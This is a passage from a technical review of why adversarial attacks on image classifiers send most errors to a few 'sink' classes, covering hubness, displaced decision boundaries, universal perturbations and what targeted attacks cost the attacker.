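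Other results avoid this problem. The canine and feline figures rely only on WordNet, which existed long before these networks. Filus and Cruz-Duarte also chose targets with BERT, a language model given only the label names. Carlini and Wagner's attack on EfficientNetV2-B0 reached BERT's most similar labels 15% of the time and its least similar ones 3% of the time. The effect is weaker than with WordNet, but the choice of targets didn't depend on the attacked network. The experiments with removed classes and changed backgrounds are better evidence still, because they change the similarity and then observe the errors.

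The most common wrong labels also partly overlap between networks. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares two CIFAR-10 networks trained with different methods and finds that 60% of their most common wrong labels under attack were the same. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would give 11%. This suggests that much of the pattern comes from the pictures themselves.

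### How a class becomes everyone's nearest neighbour

It's not clear how similarity between classes would create a sink, because distance is symmetric. If deer are close to cats, then cats are equally close to deer, so each should be misclassified as the other equally often, as is roughly true of cats and dogs.

A small example with five classes shows how this can happen. The class Centre has its mean at (0, 0), East at (3, 0), West at (−3, 0), North at (0, 3) and South at (0, −3). The classifier gives each point the label of the nearest mean, so every boundary lies halfway between two means.

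Now take a picture at East's mean. The distances to the other regions are:

- **Centre:** 1.5, because its region begins at (1.5, 0).
- **North and South:** $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2} \approx 2.12$, because their regions begin at (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5).
- **West:** 4.5, because its region begins at (−1.5, 0).

The attack that needs the smallest change therefore sends East to Centre, and the same goes for West, North and South. A picture at Centre's mean is 1.5 from all four outer regions, so its errors split four ways. With 100 pictures at each mean, the table under attack is:

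| True class | Centre | East | West | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| East | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Centre receives 400 of the 500 errors, giving it a CFPS of 0.8, compared with 0.2 if the errors were spread evenly. Although every distance in the example is symmetric, the nearest-neighbour relationships are not. Centre is East's only nearest neighbour, while East is one of four classes equally near to Centre.

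Targeted attacks on the same five classes give a different picture, which depends on the budget:

| Budget | Outer classes that can reach Centre | Classes that can reach East |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.12 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2.12 to 4.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Above 4.5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With a large enough budget, Centre is no easier to reach than any other class, much as similarity stopped mattering when Filus and Cruz-Duarte used PGD. An untargeted attack that looks for the smallest change would still send every input to Centre. So similarity can produce a strong sink in an untargeted test and none in a targeted one.

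### Hubs

Researchers who work with large collections of data know this effect as hubness. A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) gives the standard count,

$$O_k(x) = |\{y : x \in N_k(y)\}|,$$

where $N_k(y)$ is the set of the $k$ points nearest to $y$. In the example, with $k = 1$, Centre has a count of 4. According to *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring and reducing the effect, hubs have caused odd music recommendations, while other items, called antihubs, never come up as neighbours at all.

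Hubs tend to be points near the middle of the data. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) sets out the reason, which comes down to one line. If $x$ is a random point from data with mean zero and $z$ is a fixed point, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 + \|z\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $z$, so the point nearest the mean, which has the smallest $\|z\|$, is on average the closest to everything else. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) answers the symmetry objection in the same way, explaining that a symmetric distance combined with a central position leads to asymmetric nearest-neighbour relations.

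The effect grows with the number of dimensions, and the five-class example shows one way this can happen. On a line, Centre could be the nearest neighbour of only two other classes, one on each side. With two axes it is the nearest neighbour of four classes, and with $d$ axes it can be the nearest neighbour of $2d$, because the outer means are 3 from Centre and at least 4.24 from one another. With 50 axes, one class could be the nearest neighbour of a hundred others.

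*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that in high dimensions all points are almost equally far apart, so a hub can be the nearest neighbour of many points without being meaningfully close to any of them. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the result in document search, where hubs can turn up for many unrelated queries. By analogy, a sink class might not look much like the classes whose adversarial examples end up in it, since it would only have to resemble them slightly more than the other classes do.

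Removing a class could test whether attack sinks are hubs. *GICDM* (2026) explains that removing the most central points from a dataset turns the next most central ones into hubs. If sinks are hubs, removing "cat" from CIFAR-10 and retraining should therefore produce a new sink, probably another animal. Tian and colleagues removed classes one at a time, but they counted the errors that disappeared, not which classes the remaining errors went to.

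The analogy is limited because these works study single points in large collections, not the decision regions of classifiers under attack. Also, the ten class means of CIFAR-10 span at most nine dimensions, however many pixels the images have, so hubness among them should be much milder than it could be among the class means of ImageNet.

### Predicting the sinks from distances

If similarity causes sinks, it should be possible to predict them before running an attack. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried this with four measures of the distance between two classes:

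- **t-SNE distance:** compress the data to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, and measure the distance between the class centres.
- **Euclidean distance:** measure the distance between the class centres without compressing the data.
- **Euclidean cosine distance:** multiply the Euclidean distance by a factor that depends on the angle between the centres. As printed, the formula takes the cosine of a number that is already a cosine, so centres in opposite directions get the same factor as centres in the same direction.
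- **Hopping distance:** link each picture to its nearest neighbours and count the links on the shortest path to the other class.

The group then drew an "adversarial map", which links two classes if the distance between them is no more than a limit that they call the forbidden distance. They assumed that the probability of an error from class $i$ to class $j$ falls with distance, $P(j \mid i) \propto 1/d(i,j)$, and scored each target by adding up these probabilities:

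$$P(j) = \sum_{i \neq j} P(j \mid i).$$

This formula expresses the claim that a class similar to many others becomes a sink. In the five-class example, it correctly ranks Centre first but gives it only 27% of the errors, compared with 80% under the smallest-change attack. Inverse distance falls too slowly to model an attack that always crosses the nearest class boundary.

Pan and colleagues tested their method with FGSM only. The hopping distance worked best, and they settled on a list of the four most susceptible target classes. If the errors were evenly spread, any four of the ten labels would receive 40% of them, or 44% if each source class had its own list. The reported accuracies were:

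| Dataset and network | Accuracy with four classes |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, simplified ImageNet network | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 99.9% |

The CIFAR-10 results look excellent, but they lack a useful baseline. A single large step can push most pictures into a few labels, and then any method that finds those labels will score well, whether or not distance is the reason. The paper instead compares its accuracies with those of two methods from work on detecting adversarial examples, which is a different task.

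The MNIST result is poor. Pan and colleagues suggest that the digits are so well separated that almost every class is susceptible. But in Wei and colleagues' MNIST table, also for FGSM, the four columns with the most errors held 78% of the total. The networks differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it shows that errors on MNIST can be highly concentrated. Distance may just be a poor predictor of where they concentrate.

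The paper's four lemmas don't add much support:

- **An attack can reach only neighbours in the map.** This is true by definition, because the map links two classes exactly when the attack can travel between them.
- **The summed probabilities identify the most susceptible classes.** The proof assumes that the probability of an error falls with distance, which is the point at issue.
- **Fewer hops mean closer class centres.** The proof places all the pictures of a class at a single point, which real classes never resemble.
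- **Errors that go to closer classes lower the entropy, a measure of how evenly the errors are spread.** The proof relies on $-p\log p$ falling as $p$ rises, but it rises until $p$ reaches about 0.37.

Other evidence counts against any explanation based on the distances between class means. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks well past the point where they made no errors on the training pictures. In such networks, the class means in the last hidden layer end up equally far apart, so no class is central or more similar to the others. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees. Yet when the group ran an untargeted attack on ordinarily trained networks of this kind, the wrong labels were still unevenly spread across the classes.

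One possible reason is that a small change to the picture can close the gap to one class much faster than the gap to another, as in the earlier example with deer and truck. The equal spacing also holds only for training pictures, not for test pictures. So the result doesn't rule out similarity as a cause, but it shows that the spacing of class means in the last layer can't be the whole explanation.

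If similarity causes the pile-up, a sink's own pictures should also be easy to push into other classes, because a class in the middle of its neighbours has close boundaries on every side. "Cat" on CIFAR-10 fits this well, but the MNIST sinks 8, 5 and 2 don't, because their own pictures were among the hardest to push out. Boundaries halfway between the classes can't easily make a class both easy to enter and hard to leave, but boundaries that lie closer to the other classes could.

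## Large decision regions and uneven training data as causes

Sinks may also form because some labels take up so much of the input space that many directions lead into them, whatever class a picture started in. Such a label could be easy to reach and hard to leave, like the MNIST digits 8, 5 and 2.

### Moving one boundary

Take the five-class example again, with Centre at the origin and the four outer means 3 units away. Leave every picture where it is, but move Centre's boundary outward by 0.5 on all four sides. The distances change as follows:

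| From | To | Boundaries halfway | Boundary moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outer mean | Centre's region | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Centre's mean | An outer region | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| East's mean | North's or South's region | 2.12 | 2.24 |

With a budget of 1.2, an attacker can now turn every outer picture into Centre but can't turn a Centre picture into anything else. If there are 100 pictures at each mean, Centre gains 400 and loses none. With the boundaries halfway between the means, the same budget would have changed no labels. With a budget above 2.0, the attacker can also move Centre pictures into other classes.

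Targeted attacks give the same result. At a budget of 1.2, all four outer classes can reach Centre, and no class can reach any other label.

Centre, however, has the smallest region of the five, a square with an area of 16, while the outer regions are unbounded. It attracts errors because its boundary lies close to the other classes' pictures, and its total size has little to do with it. In high dimensions, a region's volume and its distance from other classes can change by very different amounts. With 50 axes and a hundred outer classes, moving the boundary outward by 0.5 multiplies Centre's volume by $(4/3)^{50}$, or about 1.8 million, but brings the boundary only half a unit closer to the outer means.

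### One perturbation for every picture

The idea that large regions attract errors comes from work on universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same change to every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one like this:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero and take the first picture.
2. Add the current perturbation to the picture. If the label stays the same, compute the smallest extra change that takes the picture across the nearest boundary, and add it to the perturbation.
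3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, bring it back to the budget's edge.
4. Move on to the next picture. Go through the whole set again until the perturbation changes the labels of a large enough share of the pictures.

The group used 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and limited the change to each pixel to 10 brightness steps out of 255. On new pictures, the perturbations changed 78% to 94% of the labels, depending on the network.

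For one network, GoogLeNet, they then drew a graph of the labels, with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if most perturbed pictures of class $i$ received the label $j$. The graph split into separate pieces, and nearly all the arrows in each piece led to a single label, which they called a dominant label. They had not specified any target label, and they hypothesised, but did not test, that the dominant labels "occupy large regions in the image space".

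Later attacks produced even stronger concentration. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, adjusted a shared perturbation so that it changed the direction of the features in a network's last hidden layer as much as possible. They counted the labels that nine ImageNet networks gave to the perturbed pictures:

| Network | Most common label | Three most common | Five most common |
|---|---|---|---|
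| AlexNet | 35% | 54% | 61% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| VGG16 | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| VGG19 | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 83% | 92% |
| ResNet152 | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| DeiT-Ti | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| DeiT-S | 64% | 72% | 74% |
| DeiT-B | 79% | 80% | 81% |

Without an attack, each label would get about 0.1% of the pictures. The most common label was "brain coral" on GoogLeNet and both VGG networks, and the other six networks each had a different one. Since all nine networks use the same ImageNet classes, the classes alone can't determine which label dominates.

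Ye and colleagues also built targeted perturbations for VGG16, aimed at "brain coral" and at ten other labels picked at random. The one aimed at "brain coral" sent 94% of the pictures to that label, while the other ten sent 73% to 84% to theirs. So "brain coral" was the easiest of the eleven to reach, but by much less than the untargeted result suggests.

The targeted results also fit poorly with the hypothesis about region size. Each of these eleven labels could be given to most of the pictures, but eleven regions can't each fill most of the space. Evidently, a label doesn't need an enormous region for most pictures to be pushed into it.

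### Random inputs as a test of size

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, tested the hypothesis more directly on VGG16. Their shared perturbation sent 90.1% of the pictures to "brain coral". If that label filled most of the input space, random noise should often lead there too. Random noise changed the label of 42.7% of the pictures, but only 50 of the 50,000 were labelled "brain coral", the number an even spread over 1,000 labels would give.

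A second test, reported in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020), used a network trained to sort short recordings into twelve classes, including "left", "up", "silence" and "unknown". The network classified a million random inputs, all of them as "silence", so by this measure "silence" takes up nearly the whole input space. But in ten runs of an untargeted universal attack, practically none of the errors were classified as "silence". "Left" or "unknown" dominated in nine of the runs.

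These tests are strong evidence against volume as the cause, but weaker evidence against a displaced boundary like the one in the five-class example. Random noise moves a picture only slightly towards any particular boundary, because most of the noise's length is in directions irrelevant to that boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise on ImageNet would need a Euclidean length of about 20,000 to change a typical picture's label, ten times the length allowed for their universal perturbation. The "brain coral" region could therefore be close to most pictures in one direction and still be very hard to reach by chance. The random sounds have a similar limitation, because they consist of static and so don't show which labels surround recordings of speech.

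The dominant label also depends on how the perturbation is built. Zhang and colleagues built perturbations from images of a single class. Repeated runs with the same class mostly gave the same dominant label, but changing the class changed the label, which wouldn't happen if the label depended only on a fixed ranking of regions by size.

The procedure used by Moosavi-Dezfooli's group may be one reason. Once the first few pictures have pushed the perturbation towards some region, the next picture starts closer to that region, so its shortest way across a boundary is more likely to lead there. A small early advantage can grow until nearly all the pictures get the same label. This would explain how "brain coral" could be only somewhat easier to reach than other labels and still be assigned to over 90% of the pictures.

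Vadillo and colleagues showed that other labels can become dominant. When they barred the attack from steering towards "left", "unknown" dominated in nine of ten runs. When they barred both labels, "up", which had rarely dominated before, did so in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one.

### Directions tied to a class

A universal perturbation looks like noise to a person, but a network can classify it like any other input. In all nine networks that Ye and colleagues attacked, the most common label for the perturbed pictures was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the average logits of the perturbed pictures had almost the same ranking as the logits of the perturbation alone. The perturbation was much smaller than the pictures, but it largely determined the network's output.

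Vadillo and colleagues then optimised small perturbations, without using any recordings, so that the network would confidently assign the perturbation itself to a given class. When they added these perturbations to recordings, most of the misclassified recordings were assigned to that class. The perturbations for "left" and "unknown" were the most effective, changing 33% and 30% of the labels on average, compared with between 17% and 26% for the other ten classes. The labels that dominated under the untargeted attack were therefore the ones whose features affected the network most. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) supports this account with more recent evidence that the networks' predictions become certain at earlier layers when a targeted universal perturbation is added than they do with clean inputs.

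Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, had already found such directions. For each class, they moved pictures of other classes to that class's boundary and measured how the boundary curved there. They then averaged these measurements over the pictures and picked out the directions in which the boundary curved most.

On a CIFAR-10 network, one of these directions was a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding or subtracting enough of it made the network label almost any picture, such as one of a deer, "frog". Another direction made the network label frogs as something else. The group found similar directions for every class.

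The "frog" score also rose and fell along the striped direction in nearly the same way for every picture. Jetley and colleagues write this as a sum,

$$F_c(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_\perp),$$

where $F_c$ is the score of class $c$, $x_d$ is how much of the direction $d$ the picture contains, and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the picture. If the sum holds, the attacker gains the same amount of "frog" score from the same amount of striping, whatever else is in the picture. That is how one change can work on very different sources.

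Every class has such directions, so they don't explain on their own why only a few labels dominate. The classes must also differ in how fast their scores rise. If a class's score rises quickly, an attacker can reach its boundary with a small change, even if its region is small overall. The model's sensitivity to a class's features is therefore one possible reason why that class's boundary lies close to other classes' pictures, as Centre's does in the example.

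### Whether the result carries over to separate attacks

Most attacks in this report change each picture separately. A dominant label under a universal perturbation isn't automatically an attack sink under PGD.

There is some evidence that universal perturbations, which are each applied to many pictures, are related to perturbations computed for single pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest perturbation for each of many pictures and found that these perturbations had much in common. A random mixture of their 100 main directions changed the labels of 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that its universal perturbation pointed in a similar direction to single-picture FGSM perturbations on MNIST. Jetley and colleagues found that FGSM and DeepFool,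 a method that searches for the smallest change for each picture, mostly use the same strongly curved directions as the universal attack.

These experiments compare directions, though, not the labels the pictures end up with. Two attacks can share many directions but combine them differently.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compares universal perturbations with perturbations made separately for each image, using targeted PGD to make both and ten broad classes built from ImageNet. When the per-image perturbations were shifted by more than eight pixels, their success rate fell to 10%, the level of chance, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect. The universal perturbations also contained patches that a person could recognise, such as a dog's head.

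To compare how much information about the target class the two kinds of perturbation contain, the group gave each training picture a random target label and added a perturbation towards that label. They then trained new networks to predict the target labels from these pictures. Only the perturbations connected the pictures with their new labels. The networks trained on separate perturbations classified 74.5% of unmodified test pictures correctly, compared with 23.2% for those trained on universal ones. When the group built each perturbation from 32 pictures instead of one, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 21.8%. Separate attacks therefore use a lot of information about the target class that a universal perturbation leaves out, and this could change which class is easiest to reach.

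In the five-class example with Centre's boundary moved, separate attacks and a universal perturbation can favour different classes. An attack that makes the smallest change to each picture separately moves East's pictures left, West's right, and so on, so Centre is the sink for all four outer classes. A universal perturbation has to move every picture the same way. A shift of 1.2 to the right takes West into Centre but leaves the other classes where they are. A shift of 3.5 takes Centre, North and South into East, and only West into Centre, which makes East the dominant label.

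So the percentages in *FG-UAP* show that concentration can be extreme when the attacker must use the same change for every image, but they aren't estimates of how concentrated ordinary attacks are. A direct comparison would run PGD on the same VGG16 network and check whether "brain coral" also receives an unusually large share of the resulting errors.

### What could move a boundary outward

**Class frequency.** A classifier that has seen many more examples of one class has good reason to prefer it in doubtful cases. Suppose that the pictures of classes $A$ and $B$ scatter around their means in bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the means are a distance $D$ apart. If the classifier always picks the more probable class, the boundary lies at

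$$\frac{D}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\ln\frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

from the mean of $A$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of training pictures. With equal numbers, the boundary is halfway. With $D = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, it moves outward by 0.5 when $A$ has about 4.5 times as many pictures as $B$. An imbalance of that size would be enough to produce the one-way flow in the five-class example.

Class frequency can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, and many of its pictures are still misclassified as "cat". *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found large differences between classes with balanced training data, with "cat" much more vulnerable than the others. This vulnerability concerns how easily pictures leave their class, not which class they end up in, but class frequency can't explain it either.

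Medi and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that pictures of cats vary so much that the "cat" region has a complicated shape, with boundaries an attack can reach from almost anywhere.

A simple example shows how a large decision region could attract adversarial examples. Two classes have equally many pictures, normally distributed along a line. The wide class is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the narrow class is centered at 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The narrow class is the more probable label between about 1.58 and 6.42, and the wide class is more probable everywhere else. A picture of the narrow class can therefore reach the wide class's region by moving in either direction. In two or more dimensions, the wide class's region completely surrounds the narrow one's.

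But about 21% of the wide class's own pictures fall inside the narrow region before any attack, while only 8% of the narrow class's pictures fall outside it. Wide variation should therefore make a class both easy to reach and easy to leave, which fits "cat" but not the MNIST sinks. Lee and colleagues found that a class's accuracy under attack was unrelated to its internal variation, which counts against the idea. Retraining a network with cats of only one or two breeds would test it directly, by showing whether fewer errors end up under "cat".

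During adversarial training, a network that can't correctly label every perturbed image within the budget for both of two neighbouring classes may lower its average loss by assigning the disputed region to one of them. The small networks from Mądry's group that gave every image the same label may be an extreme case. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that adversarial training also widens the differences in robustness between classes, though it doesn't show that the sinks grow.

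*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* gives the clearest reports of errors collapsing into one class after adversarial training. The errors piled up under "Meadows" in images of the University of Pavia and under "Grapes untrained" in images of the Salinas Valley. Two sets of ordinary satellite photographs, EuroSAT and SAT-4, had no dominant class.

The study attributes the difference to the strong correlation between neighbouring wavelengths in a hyperspectral image, which means a perturbation can distort the whole spectrum. To measure this, the study treats the average spectrum of each class as a vector and computes its average angle to those of the other classes. Under attack, the angle fell from 65.0° to 49.9° for "Meadows" and from 70.7° to 54.2° for "Bare soil". The attacked spectra of bare soil also looked more like vegetation, which would explain why so many errors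 came from that class.

This explanation also relies partly on similarity between classes, but here the attack itself makes the classes more similar. Class frequency could still contribute, since land cover is rarely divided evenly and a network trained on far more meadow than gravel may be biased toward predicting "Meadows". The study's remedies don't separate the two causes. On the Pavia images, giving more weight to spectrally similar classes raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 75.3% to 80.2%, and a weighting based partly on class frequency raised it to 80.1%.

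It's also unclear how much of the collapse comes from adversarial training. The study compares clean and attacked pictures on adversarially trained networks, but doesn't show how the pattern of errors differs from that of an ordinarily trained network. Its main diagrams link pairs of confused classes without showing which class is mistaken for the other, so the claim that "Meadows" absorbs errors depends on the study's separate class-by-class counts.

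### Telling a displaced boundary from similarity

Both explanations can produce a full column, but they predict different results elsewhere:

| Measurement | Similar classes, boundaries halfway | Displaced boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the sink's own pictures out | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest change into the sink and back out | About equal | Smaller going in |
| Sources of the errors | Mostly similar classes | Can include dissimilar classes |
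| Retraining with fewer pictures of the sink | Little effect | Fewer errors in the column, if frequency moved the boundary |

The evidence favours different explanations in different cases. The similarity explanation fits "cat" on CIFAR-10 better, while a displaced boundary fits the MNIST sinks. Images from nearly every class are misclassified as "brain coral", but only under universal perturbations.

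Some cases may involve both. Radji (2022) repeated the Moosavi-Dezfooli group's experiment in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, using a smaller dataset with 20 classes. A few dominant labels appeared again, but the errors also grouped by category, with strong links between animals such as cats and dogs. This was a small student project with one network and one perturbation, so this mixed pattern needs checking on a larger scale.

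The second row of the table offers the most direct test. For each pair of classes, one could find the smallest budget at which half the pictures of $i$ can be misclassified as $j$, and the smallest budget for the reverse. If pictures consistently need a smaller budget to enter a sink class than to leave it, the sink's boundary is displaced. The test should use strong targeted attacks, or one-to-one verification on small networks, because an untargeted attack might be biased toward one direction. Repeating the test after changing only the number of training pictures in the sink class would show how much of the displacement comes from class frequency.

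## When a frequently reached class is a security risk

Medi and colleagues regard the pile-up under "cat" as an opening for attackers, who could use it to get other pictures misclassified. Nobody gains much from a false cat, but the same reasoning applies to labels that matter:

1. Attacked inputs often end up in class $c$.
2. The label $c$ gives its holder a privilege or sets off an action.
3. Attackers can therefore get that privilege or action cheaply.

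The first premise holds for some networks and attacks but not others, and it can hold without a sink. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) observes that untargeted attacks on cats tend to produce dogs, and concludes that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted. If a system granted access to any image classified as "dog", untargeted attacks on cat images would often gain access, even if attacks on truck images never did.

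Errors may often land in one class when the attacker doesn't choose the label, but that frequency doesn't show how much effort it takes to get that label deliberately. An attacker who does choose may get any other label with nearly the same effort.

### From a full column to a cost

Suppose that $a_i$ attacked inputs of class $i$ reach a system each year, that a share $q_{ij}$ of them receive the label $j$, and that each such error costs $c_{ij}$. The expected harm per year is

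$$H = \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} a_i\, q_{ij}\, c_{ij}.$$

If attackers choose their targets, $a_i$ becomes $a_{ij}$, the number of attempts on class-$i$ inputs aimed at class $j$, and $q_{ij}$ becomes the success rate of those attempts. A sink raises the values of $q_{ij}$ in one column. If errors in that column do almost no harm, the sink may reduce the overall harm, because inputs misclassified as that class aren't misclassified as a more harmful one.

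Suppose a door opens when a classifier labels an image as one particular digit. An attacker who applies untargeted FGSM to an MNIST image of a random other digit would get in 29.8% of the time if the door opens for "8" and 1.4% of the time if it opens for "6", based on the table that Wei and colleagues published. If the door locks after three failures and the tries are independent, the attacker would get in 65% of the time with "8" and 4% with "6".

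A real attacker who knew the table would bring a four to the "8" door rather than a random digit, because fours become eights 57.1% of the time. The best choice against a "6" door is a zero, which works 3.7% of the time. Even the worst choice against an "8" door, also a zero, works more often, at 8.2%.

These figures come from one network and one attack. In the MNIST table of *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), "8" received on average 9.7% of the other digits' errors, slightly less than an even share, and "9" received 16.2%. A designer who chose "9" to open the door because the first network rarely produced it would have chosen a digit that attackers could reach more easily than "8" on this second network.

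### An attacker who wants any error

A saboteur may only want the system to fail. Robust accuracy already measures how often that attacker succeeds, and the sink affects only how much harm the failures do.

Such attacks can be very simple. The image filter in *Almost for Free* can be as small as a 3×3 grid of numbers. The attacker slides it over the picture once and adds the result to the picture, without computing any gradients at that point. Filters of this size changed 30% to 80% of the labels, depending on the network, and they often worked on networks other than the one used to build them. An attacker who reused such a filter could not choose which wrong label the network gave. If the most common wrong label happened to trigger an action, the attacker would trigger it without having planned to.

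### An attacker who wants one label

The main objection to the argument is that an attacker who can target a specific class doesn't need a frequently reached one. Filus and Cruz-Duarte found that PGD can produce almost any label on ordinary ImageNet networks.

An attacker can control how often each wrong label appears. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes an attack that picks a target at random for each input. The attacker optimises a matrix of target probabilities, with one row per source class, so that the labels come out in the desired proportions. On a network that recognises spoken commands, the results came close to those proportions, and most attacks still succeeded. This attacker could make any class a frequent wrong label, or keep errors away from a class that would normally attract many.

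The question is then how much more it costs to aim. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this in June 2026 on three sets of pictures:

- **VegSeed:** 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- **Food-30:** 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- **ResynthDB:** 17,411 artificial pictures, which the classifier has to assign to the ten AI image generators that made them.

They shrank every picture to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels to vary the resolution while keeping the subject the same. For each dataset and resolution, they trained 16 networks, combining four designs with four kinds of training or defence, for a total of 192. The defences were adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and a program that removes noise.

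The attack was PGD with tiny steps and practically no limit on the size of the change. It stopped as soon as the label changed, which gave an estimate of the smallest change needed for each picture. The group then recorded the size of change that was enough for 90% of the pictures. They ran the targeted attacks on the most robust of the 16 networks, aiming at each class in turn.

They report mean squared changes, and the square root of the ratio between two of these gives the ratio of their Euclidean lengths. The table shows how many times longer the change had to be when the attacker insisted on one label:

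| Dataset | Target | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food-30 | Average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

Aiming for an average target class takes a change one and a half to two times as large as an untargeted attack needs, but the changes are still small. On VegSeed at 64×64, the typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value rises from 6.6 brightness steps to 12.9 when the attacker aims for a particular class. At 400×400 it rises from 1.7 to 2.5, which hardly anyone would notice.

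The absolute gap shrank as resolution increased on all three datasets, but the evidence that the ratio also shrank is weaker. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because the same design, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every resolution. The average ratio on Food-30 fell from 1.89 to 1.62. On VegSeed, the most robust design changed between 64×64 and 128×128, so the change of network may explain some of the drop.

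On ResynthDB the ratio went back up at 400×400. The group suggests that the changes had become so small that numerical noise affected the ratio. But the network there was also different, which could be part of the reason. It was based on CLIP, compressed its input and shrank every picture to 224×224 pixels.

The hardest target class needed a change 16% to 37% longer than the average target class did, and this difference didn't clearly shrink as resolution increased. The group found no pair of classes for which the attack was practically impossible. They tabulate results for the average and hardest targets but not the easiest, so the table doesn't show how much effort a sink saves an attacker.

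### Why the theory doesn't settle it

The same study proves a theorem that predicts the narrowing. It relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in a cube with very many dimensions nearly every point lies relatively close to any set that isn't tiny. Let $n$ be the number of colour values in a picture, and suppose that every decision region fills at least a share $V_0$ of the cube of all possible pictures. If $\gamma$ is the mean squared change at which the untargeted guarantee holds, the targeted guarantee holds at

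$$\gamma^{i\to j} = \gamma\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n \gamma}}\right)^2.$$

The second term in the brackets is the extra distance an attacker has to cover because the target region is small. This distance depends on $V_0$ and not on $n$, while the length of a change with a fixed $\gamma$ grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the extra distance matters less as $n$ grows. With $V_0 = 1\%$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the targeted change may be 3.2 times as long at 64×64 but only 1.35 times as long at 400×400.

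The theorem guarantees a success probability of at least $1 - U_i e^{-\pi n\gamma}$, where $U_i$ is the highest density of class $i$. This bound is useful only if the pictures of a class are spread widely over the cube, and the group's own measurements show that they aren't. The group enclosed each class in a box with a volume of about $e^{-\lambda n}$, and the average $\lambda$ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96.

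The density is then at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the guarantee is informative only if $\pi\gamma$ is larger than $\lambda$. Even with the smaller value of $\lambda$, 0.80, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.25. That is a typical change of half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture grey. The targeted attacks in the experiments needed a $\gamma$ of less than 0.005. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding untargeted bound becomes meaningless on their data, and the targeted bound has the same form.

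The assumption about $V_0$ is also doubtful. The group considers it reasonable because the regions have an average volume of $1/m$. But in the speech network that Vadillo and colleagues tested, "silence" seems to leave almost no volume for the other labels. A small $V_0$ matters little by itself because the formula uses its logarithm, but if $V_0$ shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, the extra difficulty of targeting a specific class never becomes negligible.

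The measurements therefore have to be judged without the theorem. They still support the objection, at least for an attacker with full access to the network and no strict limit on the change.

### An attacker who accepts any of several labels

*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes students who want to open a gradebook that only professors and teaching assistants may see. A student can get in by passing as any one of these people, but not by passing as another student. Neither an untargeted test nor a test with one target measures this risk.

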